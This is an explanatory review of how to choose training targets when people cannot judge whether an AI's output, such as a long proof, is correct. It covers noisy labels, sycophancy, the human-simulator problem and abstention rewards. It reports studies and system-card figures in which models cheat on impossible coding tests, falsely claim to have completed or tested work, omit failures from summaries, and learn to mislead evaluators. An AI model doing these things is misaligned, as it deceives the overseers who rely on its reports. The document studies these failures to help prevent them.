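# Choosing a corrective training target when humans cannot judge the right AI output

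## What is known when an AI fails at a task nobody can grade

Developers of large language models correct unwanted behaviour by collecting cases in which a model did badly, deciding what it should have done, and training it further until it does that more often. The corrective target is the output or behaviour that this training demonstrates or rewards. For everyday faults, the target is easy to find. If a model gets a sum wrong, its developers train it toward the correct answer. The target is harder to find when developers cannot do or check the work themselves, because they may be sure that something went wrong without knowing what the correct output would be.

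The problem grows as models take on harder work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on training models with human feedback, the alignment researcher Jan Leike showed this as a graph with two lines. The difficulty of the tasks that AI can tackle rises with progress in the field, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not keep up. Beyond the point where the lines cross, a person's judgment of an output can differ from the ground truth, which is whether the output is actually correct, even if nobody can tell.

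Suppose a developer asks a model to prove an open conjecture, and the model submits a forty-page proof. A reader finds a counterexample showing that lemma 14, an intermediate result on which the later steps depend, is false. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whether a different lemma could replace lemma 14, or whether the remaining pages contain other mistakes. The developer wants to train on this failure and has to decide what to train toward.

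### How a correction changes a model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one according to those probabilities. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs. The developer supplies a prompt x and a target output y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, and an optimiser changes the weights so as to lower the loss

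L = −Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the target. The loss falls as the target becomes likelier. Nothing in the formula depends on whether y is true, so the method passes on a wrong example as faithfully as a right one. It also needs somebody to write y. Here y would be a correct proof or a disproof, and nobody has either.

Reinforcement learning needs no example. The model produces outputs of its own and an evaluator (a person, another model or an automatic procedure) gives each one a reward r. In the basic version of the method, the update then moves the weights in the direction

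(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

where b is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same prompt. Outputs that score above the baseline become likelier and outputs below it less likely. The evaluator's recorded verdict, from which the reward comes, is the label.

The developer could give the flawed proof a reward of zero, but learning that a proof is wrong provides far less information than learning which proof is right. Suppose the model might write any of a thousand proofs, all equally likely, and exactly one is correct. Learning which one is correct rules out the other 999 and provides about 10 bits of information (a bit is the information in one fair coin toss). Learning that one particular proof is wrong rules out only that proof and provides about 0.0014 bits. The two verdicts are equally informative on a yes-or-no question, because ruling out one answer leaves only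 the correct one, but a forty-page proof has far more than two possible versions.

The update has the same weakness. Lowering the probability of one proof raises the probability of other outputs, including every other flawed proof the model was inclined to write. In the simplest case, each rises in proportion to how likely it already was. The model learns only when some attempts score higher than others. If they all score zero, r equals b each time and it learns nothing. When no one has a correct proof to compare with, the higher-scoring proofs may just be those in which the reader missed the mistake. This kind of training rewards evaluator-pleasing, behaviour that raises approval without raising correctness, and experiments have found that training on approval can make evaluators easier to mislead.

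### How a failure comes to light

People can recognize a failure on such a task because confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it, as Leike notes about bugs in computer code. The reader may have taken a week to find the counterexample to lemma 14, but a colleague can verify it in minutes.

Some failures can be detected because the model contradicts itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which a user asks about something that does not exist, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once in a way that takes X for granted ("How is X usually applied?"). Anthropic scores a model as dishonest if it rejects the premise in the first form and goes along with it in the second. The testers knew that the premises were false, but they could have detected a fault without knowing this, because the two replies cannot both be right.

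In other failures, the model reports something that doesn't exist or didn't happen. A reader may look up a cited paper and find no such paper. In another of Anthropic's tests, 500 prompts ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool for doing so, so any output it presents as the result is made up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 includes a case in which the model claimed to have tested its work end to end but had not, which a record of the session is enough to establish. Failed predictions are discovered by observing the outcome, as when a model explains why a reaction must occur and it doesn't.

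People can find an error in an AI's output and still not know what the right output is. A false lemma removes the support for a theorem but leaves the theorem undecided, just as a fabricated citation leaves the cited claim undecided. A failed prediction counts against the theory or one of the assumptions behind the prediction, and often nobody can tell which. Discovering that an AI reported a test it never ran is more useful to the developer. The developer still doesn't know whether the code works, but knows the report should have said that no test took place, and can correct the report even without being able to correct the code.

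Overconfidence can be treated the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. That is a fault whether or not the answer is right. Opus 5 was also more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up factual claims slightly more often, so a more accurate model is not necessarily more honest.

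### Three kinds of task

Once a failure is known, the choice of target depends on who or what could judge the next attempt. On some tasks a procedure can judge it, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for a formal proof. On others no procedure exists, but experts can judge reliably with effort, as an experienced editor can with a piece of writing. On still others, human judgement errs in a consistent direction.

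*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about this last group. It calls tasks with clear evaluation criteria crisp and tasks without them fuzzy, and notes that a fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph almost without error, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right. The paper defines hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Its main examples come from alignment research, such as deciding how far the results of an honesty test on a small model apply to a larger one.

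The flawed proof is hard to classify in this scheme. Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result as a crisp task, which is clearly right when the proof is in a formal language. But readers can check a forty-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose only as well as their abilities allow, and the paper lists compelling but false proofs among the mistakes of current models. Until somebody translates the proof into a form a program can check, the developer has to treat it much like a hard-to-supervise task.

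Their central claim is that errors in AI-generated research will collect where reviewers miss them, mainly because training optimises for the reviewers' approval. If reviewers catch most slips in algebra but few unjustified assumptions, training on their verdicts penalises the slips and often rewards the assumptions. After enough rounds, the remaining errors are largely unjustified assumptions, and the reviewers, who now find little to object to, have reason to be more confident in the work than it deserves.

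According to the paper, several other features of AI work make matters worse. Models make mistakes that no human would make, and reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give the name scheming_test.py to a file that contains a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), which would tell the model under test what the test is for. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to hurry, and the agents may come to rely on arguments that no human can follow. Because copies of a model share weights and training data, ten papers by such agents may rest on the same mistake. Human reviewers share biases as well, so a second reviewer's approval of the forty-page proof adds less than a truly independent judge's would.

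Scientists have often corrected bad judgements by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues do not think alignment research can count on this, because a mistaken assurance that a powerful system is safe could lead to its release before anyone finds the mistake.

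The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. The step about optimisation pressure assumes only that training favours approved work and that reviewers miss some errors more often than others, and both assumptions are hard to doubt. The size of the effect is less certain. The paper acknowledges that many errors of current models are still relatively easy to catch, and every example it gives is one that somebody caught. Evidence for undetected errors will always be indirect, which is a reason to look for settings where the experimenter knows the truth and nobody else does.

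### Impossible tasks

One such setting is a task that has no solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, consists of programming problems whose tests contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, the designers changed one expected value, as if an addition test listed 5 as the answer to 2 + 2. In the "conflicting" version, they added a check that contradicts another. A correct program must fail these tests, so any program that passes has cheated, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the expected value.

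We therefore know the right output, which is for the AI to admit that it could not do the task as specified. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), an experimental study, gave coding problems with a faulty test to 20,111 agents from six leading models. Every prompt told the agents not to modify tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could abort, or could solve the problem properly and let the faulty test fail.

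Models often do neither. GPT-5, the strongest model that Zhong and colleagues tested, cheated on 54.0% of the conflicting tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, despite prompts designed to discourage it. Cheating was less common on short, self-contained problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

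These rates carry some measurement error. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens to models rewarded for misbehaviour in training, leaves out 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting tasks from SWE-bench because the altered test files were broken. Some did not compile. A cheating program can hardly pass a test file that does not run, so rates over the full set may be somewhat too low.

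Bowkis and colleagues cite two later figures to support their view that such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, a number they take from Anthropic's system card for that model, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 confirms the 29%, which comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that ran its Impossible Coding Task on a representative late version of the model. GPT-5.4 had lied in 7% of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10%, and GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action. The 45% is the rate of attempts to cheat, whereas the 29% is the rate of false reports, and a model could cheat and then admit it.

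Newer system cards include related measurements on a different type of task. Anthropic showed models the record of a coding session that had partly failed and asked them to summarize it. Claude Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions that the models had not produced these records themselves and that the sessions were shorter than many in which the problem arises in practice. Progress has also been uneven across developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 tends to go beyond what the user intended in coding work more than GPT-5.5 does.

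None of the high figures predicts the rate in ordinary use. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that in about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' real coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. Every attempt at an impossible task creates a pressure that everyday work creates only occasionally.

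Developers can choose a training target more easily when a task is deliberately impossible, because the designers know that no solution exists and can reward the model whenever it honestly admits it found none. A model that gave up on everything would get a perfect score on these tasks, so researchers also measure how many of the unaltered problems it solves. With the open theorem, no one knows whether giving up would have been right.

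### What the flawed proof leaves to train toward

Without a correct proof to imitate, the developer still has a number of candidates.

| Target | What it would mean for the flawed proof |
|---|---|
| Abstention | The model states that it has no proof and offers none. |
| Referral | The model passes its attempt to a mathematician, who decides what to do with it. |
| Stated confidence | The model submits the proof together with a probability that it is correct. |
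| Confession | In a separate report, rewarded only for honesty, the model names lemma 14 as a step it did not establish. |
| Checkable answer | The model proves a narrower theorem in a form that a program can verify. |
| Labels from debate | Two models argue over the proof before a judge, whose verdict becomes the label. |
| Labels from assisted judging | A reader marks the proof with the help of an AI critic. |
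| Easier tasks | The model trains on theorems whose proofs experts can grade, in the hope that sound habits carry over. |
| Own consistency | Training rewards the model when its separate attempts agree, for instance on whether lemma 14 holds. |

Abstention, referral, stated confidence, confession and checkable answers change what counts as a good output. With debate, assisted judging, easier tasks and consistency, the target is still a correct proof, and the aim is to find a better source of labels or training examples. Both approaches require someone to check whether the labels can be trusted, which nobody can do on the open theorem itself.

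### Sandwiching

Researchers avoid this problem by experimenting with questions that someone can answer. In a design called sandwiching, the model is more capable than the evaluators under study but less capable than a group of experts. The researchers choose questions that the experts can settle and withhold the experts' answers from the evaluators. The evaluators then approve or reject the model's outputs, either alone or with the aid being tested. Afterwards, the researchers use the experts' answers to count how many correct and how many wrong outputs the evaluators approved. They can also train a model on the evaluators' labels and have the experts grade its outputs.

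To prepare for the flawed proof, the developer could collect model-written proofs of theorems that specialists have already settled and give them to graduate students from another field. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks like this, which are easy for experts to supervise but hard for non-experts, as stand-ins for the tasks that worry them. They also suggest research problems that people solved only after the model's training data ended, because the known result can be used in place of an expert's judgment.

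Leike says that sandwiching works only where there are experts one can trust. He prefers planting flaws, a method in which researchers take a real answer from a model, damage it in some subtle way, and show each evaluator either the original or the damaged version at random to see whether they find the damage. The researchers need to know only that one version is worse than the other, so they don't need an expert who can solve the whole problem. A listener at the talk objected that evaluators might learn to recognise tampering rather than error. Leike agreed and added that an AI assistant might be good at recognising planted flaws. Flaws that humans plant also tend to be easier to find than the ones a model produces unprompted.

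Either design yields error rates for problems whose answers somebody already knows. To apply those rates to the open theorem, the developer must assume that readers are about as accurate on it. They will probably be less accurate, since the theorem is open partly because it is hard.

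## Estimate how often the labels would be wrong, and what that teaches

Suppose the developer runs the sandwiching experiment, and the graduate students approve 85% of the correct proofs (their true approval rate, t) and 55% of the wrong ones (their false approval rate, f). Suppose also that 30% of the model's proofs are correct, so p = 0.3. These numbers are hypothetical.

The students do better than chance, because they approve correct proofs more often than wrong ones. Whether training on their verdicts would improve the model even slightly depends on which wrong proofs they approve, and on whether the model can learn to write more proofs like those.

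### How approval depends on correctness and persuasion

A proof can earn approval by being correct and convincing the reader, which happens with probability pt, or by being wrong and convincing the reader anyway, which happens with probability (1 − p)f. The approval rate is the sum:

a = pt + (1 − p)f = 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.64.

Out of 1,000 proofs, the students approve 640, and 385 of those are wrong, so an approved proof is more likely to be wrong than right. Their rejections are far more reliable, since 315 of the 360 proofs they reject are wrong. Altogether, 430 of the 1,000 labels are mistaken.

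Training on these labels pushes a upward. The model can raise a by proving more theorems correctly, which raises p, or by making its wrong proofs more convincing, which raises f. The slopes show how much each change is worth:

∂a/∂p = t − f = 0.30

∂a/∂f = 1 − p = 0.70.

Raising p by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the approval rate, while raising f by 0.1 adds 0.07. If p falls to 0.2 and f rises to 0.65, the model gets worse but the approval rate rises from 0.64 to 0.69. On hard tasks, then, approval responds more to persuasion than to correctness. With the same readers, this reverses only if the model is already right more than 70% of the time.

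These slopes are per unit of p or f, not per unit of training effort. If the model could easily learn to prove more theorems but could hardly make its mistakes more convincing, training would still mostly raise p. For an open conjecture, training seems more likely to mostly raise f, but the formula can't establish that.

The formula also treats f as a constant, but f is an average over the mistakes the model makes. Suppose half of the wrong proofs contain an algebra error, which the students miss 30% of the time, and half contain an unjustified assumption, which they miss 80% of the time. Then f is 0.55. If training shifts the mix until 80% of the wrong proofs contain an unjustified assumption, f rises to 0.70, even though the students read as carefully as before.

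### Random and systematic errors

Two groups of readers with the same t and f can teach a model very different things, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluator's error as random if, given whether the output is correct, the error doesn't depend on the task or anything else about the output. A systematic error depends on some feature of the task or output, such as a keyword or closeness to the right answer. A model can learn to produce that feature, but it can do nothing to cause a random error.

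A formula for the ideal end point of training shows how much this matters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard case in which training maximises reward but penalises departures from the original model. The best possible model then multiplies the original probability of each output y by a factor that grows with its reward:

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)),

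where β measures how hard the training pushes toward reward.

If the students' errors are random and a fresh reader judges every submission, each correct proof gets an average reward of 0.85 and each wrong one 0.55. As β grows, the model writes a larger share of correct proofs, and in the limit it writes only correct ones. If the errors are instead systematic, so that the students always approve the same 640 proofs and reject the same 360, the model concentrates on the 640 as β grows. In the limit, its approval rate is 100%, but only 255 in 640 of its proofs, or 40%, are correct.

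Real training stops well short of these limits and can also lead a model to outputs it would never have written before. For random errors, the sign of t − f still decides the direction. If t − f is positive, the model learns at a speed proportional to it, and if it is negative, performance collapses. This is the main result of a mathematical analysis, *Rate or Fate?* (2026), as summarised in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic evaluators. In the analysis's accompanying tests on code generation, models trained with a correct evaluator scored 20.8. With t − f = 0.3, they scored 16.0 when false rejections were more common and 14.6 when false approvals were, and the students' errors are of this second kind.

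Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic errors on training with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the true answer. They trained two small models with a correct checker and then with deliberately faulty ones. Moderate random errors slowed the training but hardly changed the models' final performance. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

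False approvals did more damage. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and within about 50 steps of training it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. The models stopped improving because almost everything they wrote earned full reward. Another checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with it and kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, reaching 64.3% accuracy in the run that Gupta and Joshi quote. When the required word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker, because the model had learned to include the word by writing Python-like code and then making up its output.

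These outcomes depended on whether the model could find the fault and what it had to do to exploit it, not on the overall error rate. Collapse could happen even when false approvals were very rare at the start, and one fault that caused a collapse became less harmful when Egashira and colleagues made the checker also accept wrong answers on the other side of the correct one. Faults also arise without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which an AI judge tended to approve stock phrases that open a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

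Human readers make errors of both sorts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into parts due to the item, the person and the circumstances. A student might misread a line because she is tired, or habitually accept anything that looks like standard topology. Or lemma 14 might resemble a well-known true result so closely that nearly everyone accepts it. Adding readers averages out fatigue and, if they differ enough, personal habits, but it doesn't reduce errors due to the item. AI judges have this problem too. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review estimated that nine leading models, judging together, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

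### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

A wrong label misleads a model most when the model would make the same mistake itself. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, explain why this happens in training against an answer key. Suppose the key wrongly gives 12 as the answer to a problem, and the model makes eight attempts. If no attempt gives 12, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so Yang and colleagues call the label inactive. If one attempt gives 12, the label is active. That attempt scores 1 against an average of 1/8, so training makes it more likely and the other seven less likely, even if some of them are correct.

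The evaluator of an open-ended proof is in a similar position. Students' skill at spotting a certain kind of gap in an argument doesn't help if the model never leaves such gaps. But if the model uses a false lemma that the students find plausible, training will entrench it. This is fairly likely, because the model learned mathematics from human writing.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems after replacing the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than a model trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct key, while its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation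 loop, in which the model exploits its existing errors and stops exploring.

Another result from their experiment suggests that labels the model seldom reproduces can do harm. When they replaced the key with random numbers, the model ended up worse than before any training, and much worse than the model trained on its own mistakes. One possible explanation is that a random number between 1 and 1,000 sometimes matches a lucky guess, so the training rewards guessing. Accuracy also fell with more inactive labels in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With 800 training problems, the average on six mathematics tests dropped from 44.5% when a tenth of the labels were inactive to 36.1% when half were.

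Label errors that match the model's own errors don't always reduce accuracy more than other errors do. But they are more dangerous to a developer who cannot check the answers, because the reward keeps rising, whereas the developer can usually tell when a model has started guessing.

### The human simulator

Systematic errors raise a deeper problem, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what the vault's camera will show, which requires working out what is happening in the room. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People want to train the AI to report whether the diamond is still there, but they can label only situations they understand.

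An AI could learn two ways of answering that fit those labels. It could report what it has worked out about the room, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would believe and report that. The paper calls the second a human simulator. Both ways give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but they differ when the thief's picture fools the person watching. If such a case gets into the training data, people will have labelled it "the diamond is there", so the human simulator will match the label and the honest answer will not.

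A model that always reported correctly which of the 1,000 proofs were sound would agree with 570 of the students' labels, while a model that perfectly predicted the students' verdicts would agree with all 1,000. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the second model, even if the first correctly identifies lemma 14 as false.

Throwing out the wrong labels would not solve the problem, even if someone could identify them. The simulator would lose its advantage, but the honest model and the simulator would then fit the data equally well. Training could still produce the honest model, because simulating a person may be more complicated than reporting what one already knows, and training may tend towards simpler solutions. Much of the 2021 report considers ideas like this and describes a case in which each would fail. Its authors wanted a method that works in the worst case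 and did not try to estimate how often a human simulator would emerge in practice.

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief, is a more familiar case of giving evaluators what they believe. Shapira and colleagues derive when training on human preferences makes it worse. Let Q be the share of the original model's replies to a prompt that endorse the user's false belief. Under the formula above, training changes that share by

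Q(1 − Q)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the replies that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over the replies that don't, and Z is the average over all of them. Under light training, sycophancy therefore grows whenever agreement earns a higher average reward than correction. Under heavier training, a few agreeable replies with very high rewards can be enough.

The term Q(1 − Q) is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same reply, so a biased evaluator has little effect on a model that nearly always gives the same reply. In the flawed-proof example, the model is close to evenly split. If the developer reveals that he expects the conjecture to be true, and readers who share his hope rate proofs more favourably than disproofs, the model will drift toward proofs. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such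 gaps in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

### What happened when models trained on imperfect approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the classic experiment on human evaluators, though it is now two years old and used models that are tiny by current standards. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains against an automatic reward that imitates human judgments. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answers. In the other, it solved programming problems from the APPS dataset. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could measure t and f directly.

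Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Training raised their approval by 6.0 to 14.3 points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

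On QuALITY, the false approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward was learned from judgments of that task. It rose almost as much when the reward was learned from the public's general preferences between chatbots. On APPS, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues computed these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

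The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model had learned to write tangled code that passed the simple tests people tend to write, and on the reading task it made up more convincing evidence. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test its evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed its evaluator's tests immediately.

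Wen and colleagues deliberately used a weak reward for programming, which required a program to pass only the two easiest tests. They chose it after watching how people checked programs, and it matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's. When they trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often and also became more accurate. This suggests that the models misled people because of the faulty reward rather than because of reinforcement learning in general.

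Developers now often use an AI judge with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions under either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three leading models.

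Under the weak judge, that share rose from about 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. Often they gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or assumed that the answer had made a point it only hinted at.

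These percentages are the share of newly approved items that were wrong, not values of f. For the students' approvals, that share would be 60%. The panel can also be wrong, though unanimous rejection is a demanding standard and probably misses some errors. A separate medical test supports the general picture. The model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained under the strong judge kept improving. But judges who compared whole answers without the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained under the strong judge. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric gave too little weight to accuracy and concision.

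To remove the doubt about the panel, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* for which a program can compute the true score exactly. A model has to cite the features of a situation that explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. One of their faulty evaluators checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but not whether any were superfluous. They call such an evaluator optimistic because it scores outputs above their true value.

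The model responded by padding its answers, for example by citing eight features when three were enough. Its score from the evaluator reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times with different models and settings. The optimistic evaluator did harm every time, clearly in seven cases. The amount of harm varied, and their attempts to explain why failed.

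### Evidence that wrong labels can be harmless

Several studies have found that models can learn well despite a surprising amount of error in the training signal. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained a model on short programming problems and corrupted some of the rewards. With up to 20% of rewards corrupted, its results were within 1 percentage point of those from training with uncorrupted rewards. With 30%, they were within about 2 points, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model still learned well when 60% of the answers in the key were wrong at random. With 90% wrong, it did worse than a model trained on a single correct example.

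Even the more worrying errors sometimes do little harm. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced part of the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answers. With up to about 30% of the answers replaced, most of their models did nearly as well as with a clean key. Beyond that, results differed more between models, and performance fell further in those with less relevant knowledge from their original training. Zhu and Kang also found a small loss of 1.5 points when a tenth of the labels repeated the model's mistakes, but the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them did.

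Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent disagreement disappears once we separate random errors from errors that follow the model's own. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from purely random rewards, possibly because it had seen the problems before. If a model improves regardless of the labels, its improvement is weak evidence that the labels were good enough.

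The figures don't apply directly to the students. Flipping 20% of verdicts at random gives t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a difference of 0.6, which is twice the students' 0.30. Random flipping would have to reach 35% to weaken the verdicts as much as the students' errors do, and Plesner and colleagues report their small losses only at lower rates. The students' errors are also unlikely to be random.

Some systematic errors do no harm either, as long as they leave the outputs in the right order. A teacher who marks every essay ten points too high still picks out the best one, and reinforcement learning mostly compares a model's attempts with one another. Arunkumar and colleagues measured ordering mistakes by "selection error", the probability that the evaluator prefers the worse of two outputs. One of their evaluators could not tell certain related features apart but had a selection error of only 0.03.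 The model trained with it reached 0.844, about the same as with the exact score. An approve-or-reject label preserves less of the order, because a sound proof and a flawed one get the same label if the students approve both.

A model may also fail to learn its evaluator's errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse a simplified learner that can represent only some of the patterns in its labels and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the learner's error is 6 when the supervisors' largest errors fall among the patterns it can learn and 3 when they don't. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. Their theorems cover linear learners, which can represent far fewer of their evaluators' quirks than a large language model can.

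They also prove that comparing supervisors with one another reveals how their errors differ but not the error they have in common, and that two situations that look identical without correct labels can call for opposite decisions. If all the students were fooled by lemma 14, comparing their answers would not reveal it. To detect that, the developer needs at least a few cases with trustworthy answers.

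### Estimating t and f from an audited sample

The developer can get such cases from the sandwiching experiment. The proofs should be a random sample of the model's work, and the specialists should grade them without seeing the students' verdicts. For 200 proofs, the results might look like this:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students approve | 51 | 77 |
| Students reject | 9 | 63 |

The estimates of t and f are 51/60 = 0.85 and 77/140 = 0.55. The standard error of a proportion q estimated from n cases is √(q(1 − q)/n), which gives 0.046 for t and 0.042 for f. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so f probably lies between 0.47 and 0.63. The difference t − f is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.062 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.42. With 200 proofs, we can tell that approval carries some information about correctness, but not precisely how much.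 Estimating the difference to within 0.05 would take about 1,200 proofs.

Checking only the proofs that the students approved would take less work, and those are the ones that training will reinforce. It would show that 77 of 128 approved proofs, or 60%, were wrong. That figure is useful, but to calculate f, the developer also needs to know how many wrong proofs the students rejected. If there are too many rejected proofs to check them all, specialists can check a random sample and scale up the result.

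Published error rates can be misread in a similar way. Mahmoud and colleagues report 82.9% agreement with the panel, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all judgments and cannot be used as f and 1 − t. The students approve 55% of wrong proofs, but their false positives would be 38.5% as a share of all judgments.

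Finding no errors in a sample of labels puts an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show that it is zero. Zhu and Kang checked 100 verdicts from an AI judge they had used to clean their data and found no mistakes. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that its true error rate was at most 3%. If the rate were 3%, the chance of 100 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when n checks find no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

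Wrongly rejected outputs are often easier to find than wrongly approved ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimated the rate of false rejections during training through an appeals process, in which a second evaluator re-examined some of the outputs the first had rejected. This helps to estimate t. For the flawed proof, a high f is the greater danger, and appeals don't reveal it because they cover only rejected outputs.

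The specialists should also record what was wrong with each incorrect proof the students approved, since the pattern of errors matters as much as the rate. If most of the 77 rest on unjustified assumptions, the developer knows that training on these labels would encourage such assumptions. The developer might then try to lower f for that kind of mistake, for instance by giving the students an AI assistant.

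The sample has to come from the model the developer will train, and the estimates go out of date as that model changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automatic evaluator rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83 although the evaluator was the same. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

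## Train the model to abstain or to refer the case

After a failure like the flawed proof, abstention is the easiest target to justify. The developer only needs to know that the proof is wrong, because "I could not prove this" would have been a better output regardless of whether the conjecture is true or anyone could repair lemma 14. With supervised fine-tuning, the developer could use that sentence as the target.

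The hard part is teaching the model when to abstain. A model trained too heavily to abstain would also do so on theorems it could have proved. Most research has therefore used reinforcement learning, with a reward for abstaining that is lower than for a right answer but higher than for a wrong one.

### The three-way reward

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. A guess then never scores less than an abstention and sometimes scores more, so the model learns to guess. A three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

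p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays only when this is positive, which means

p > L/(1 + L).

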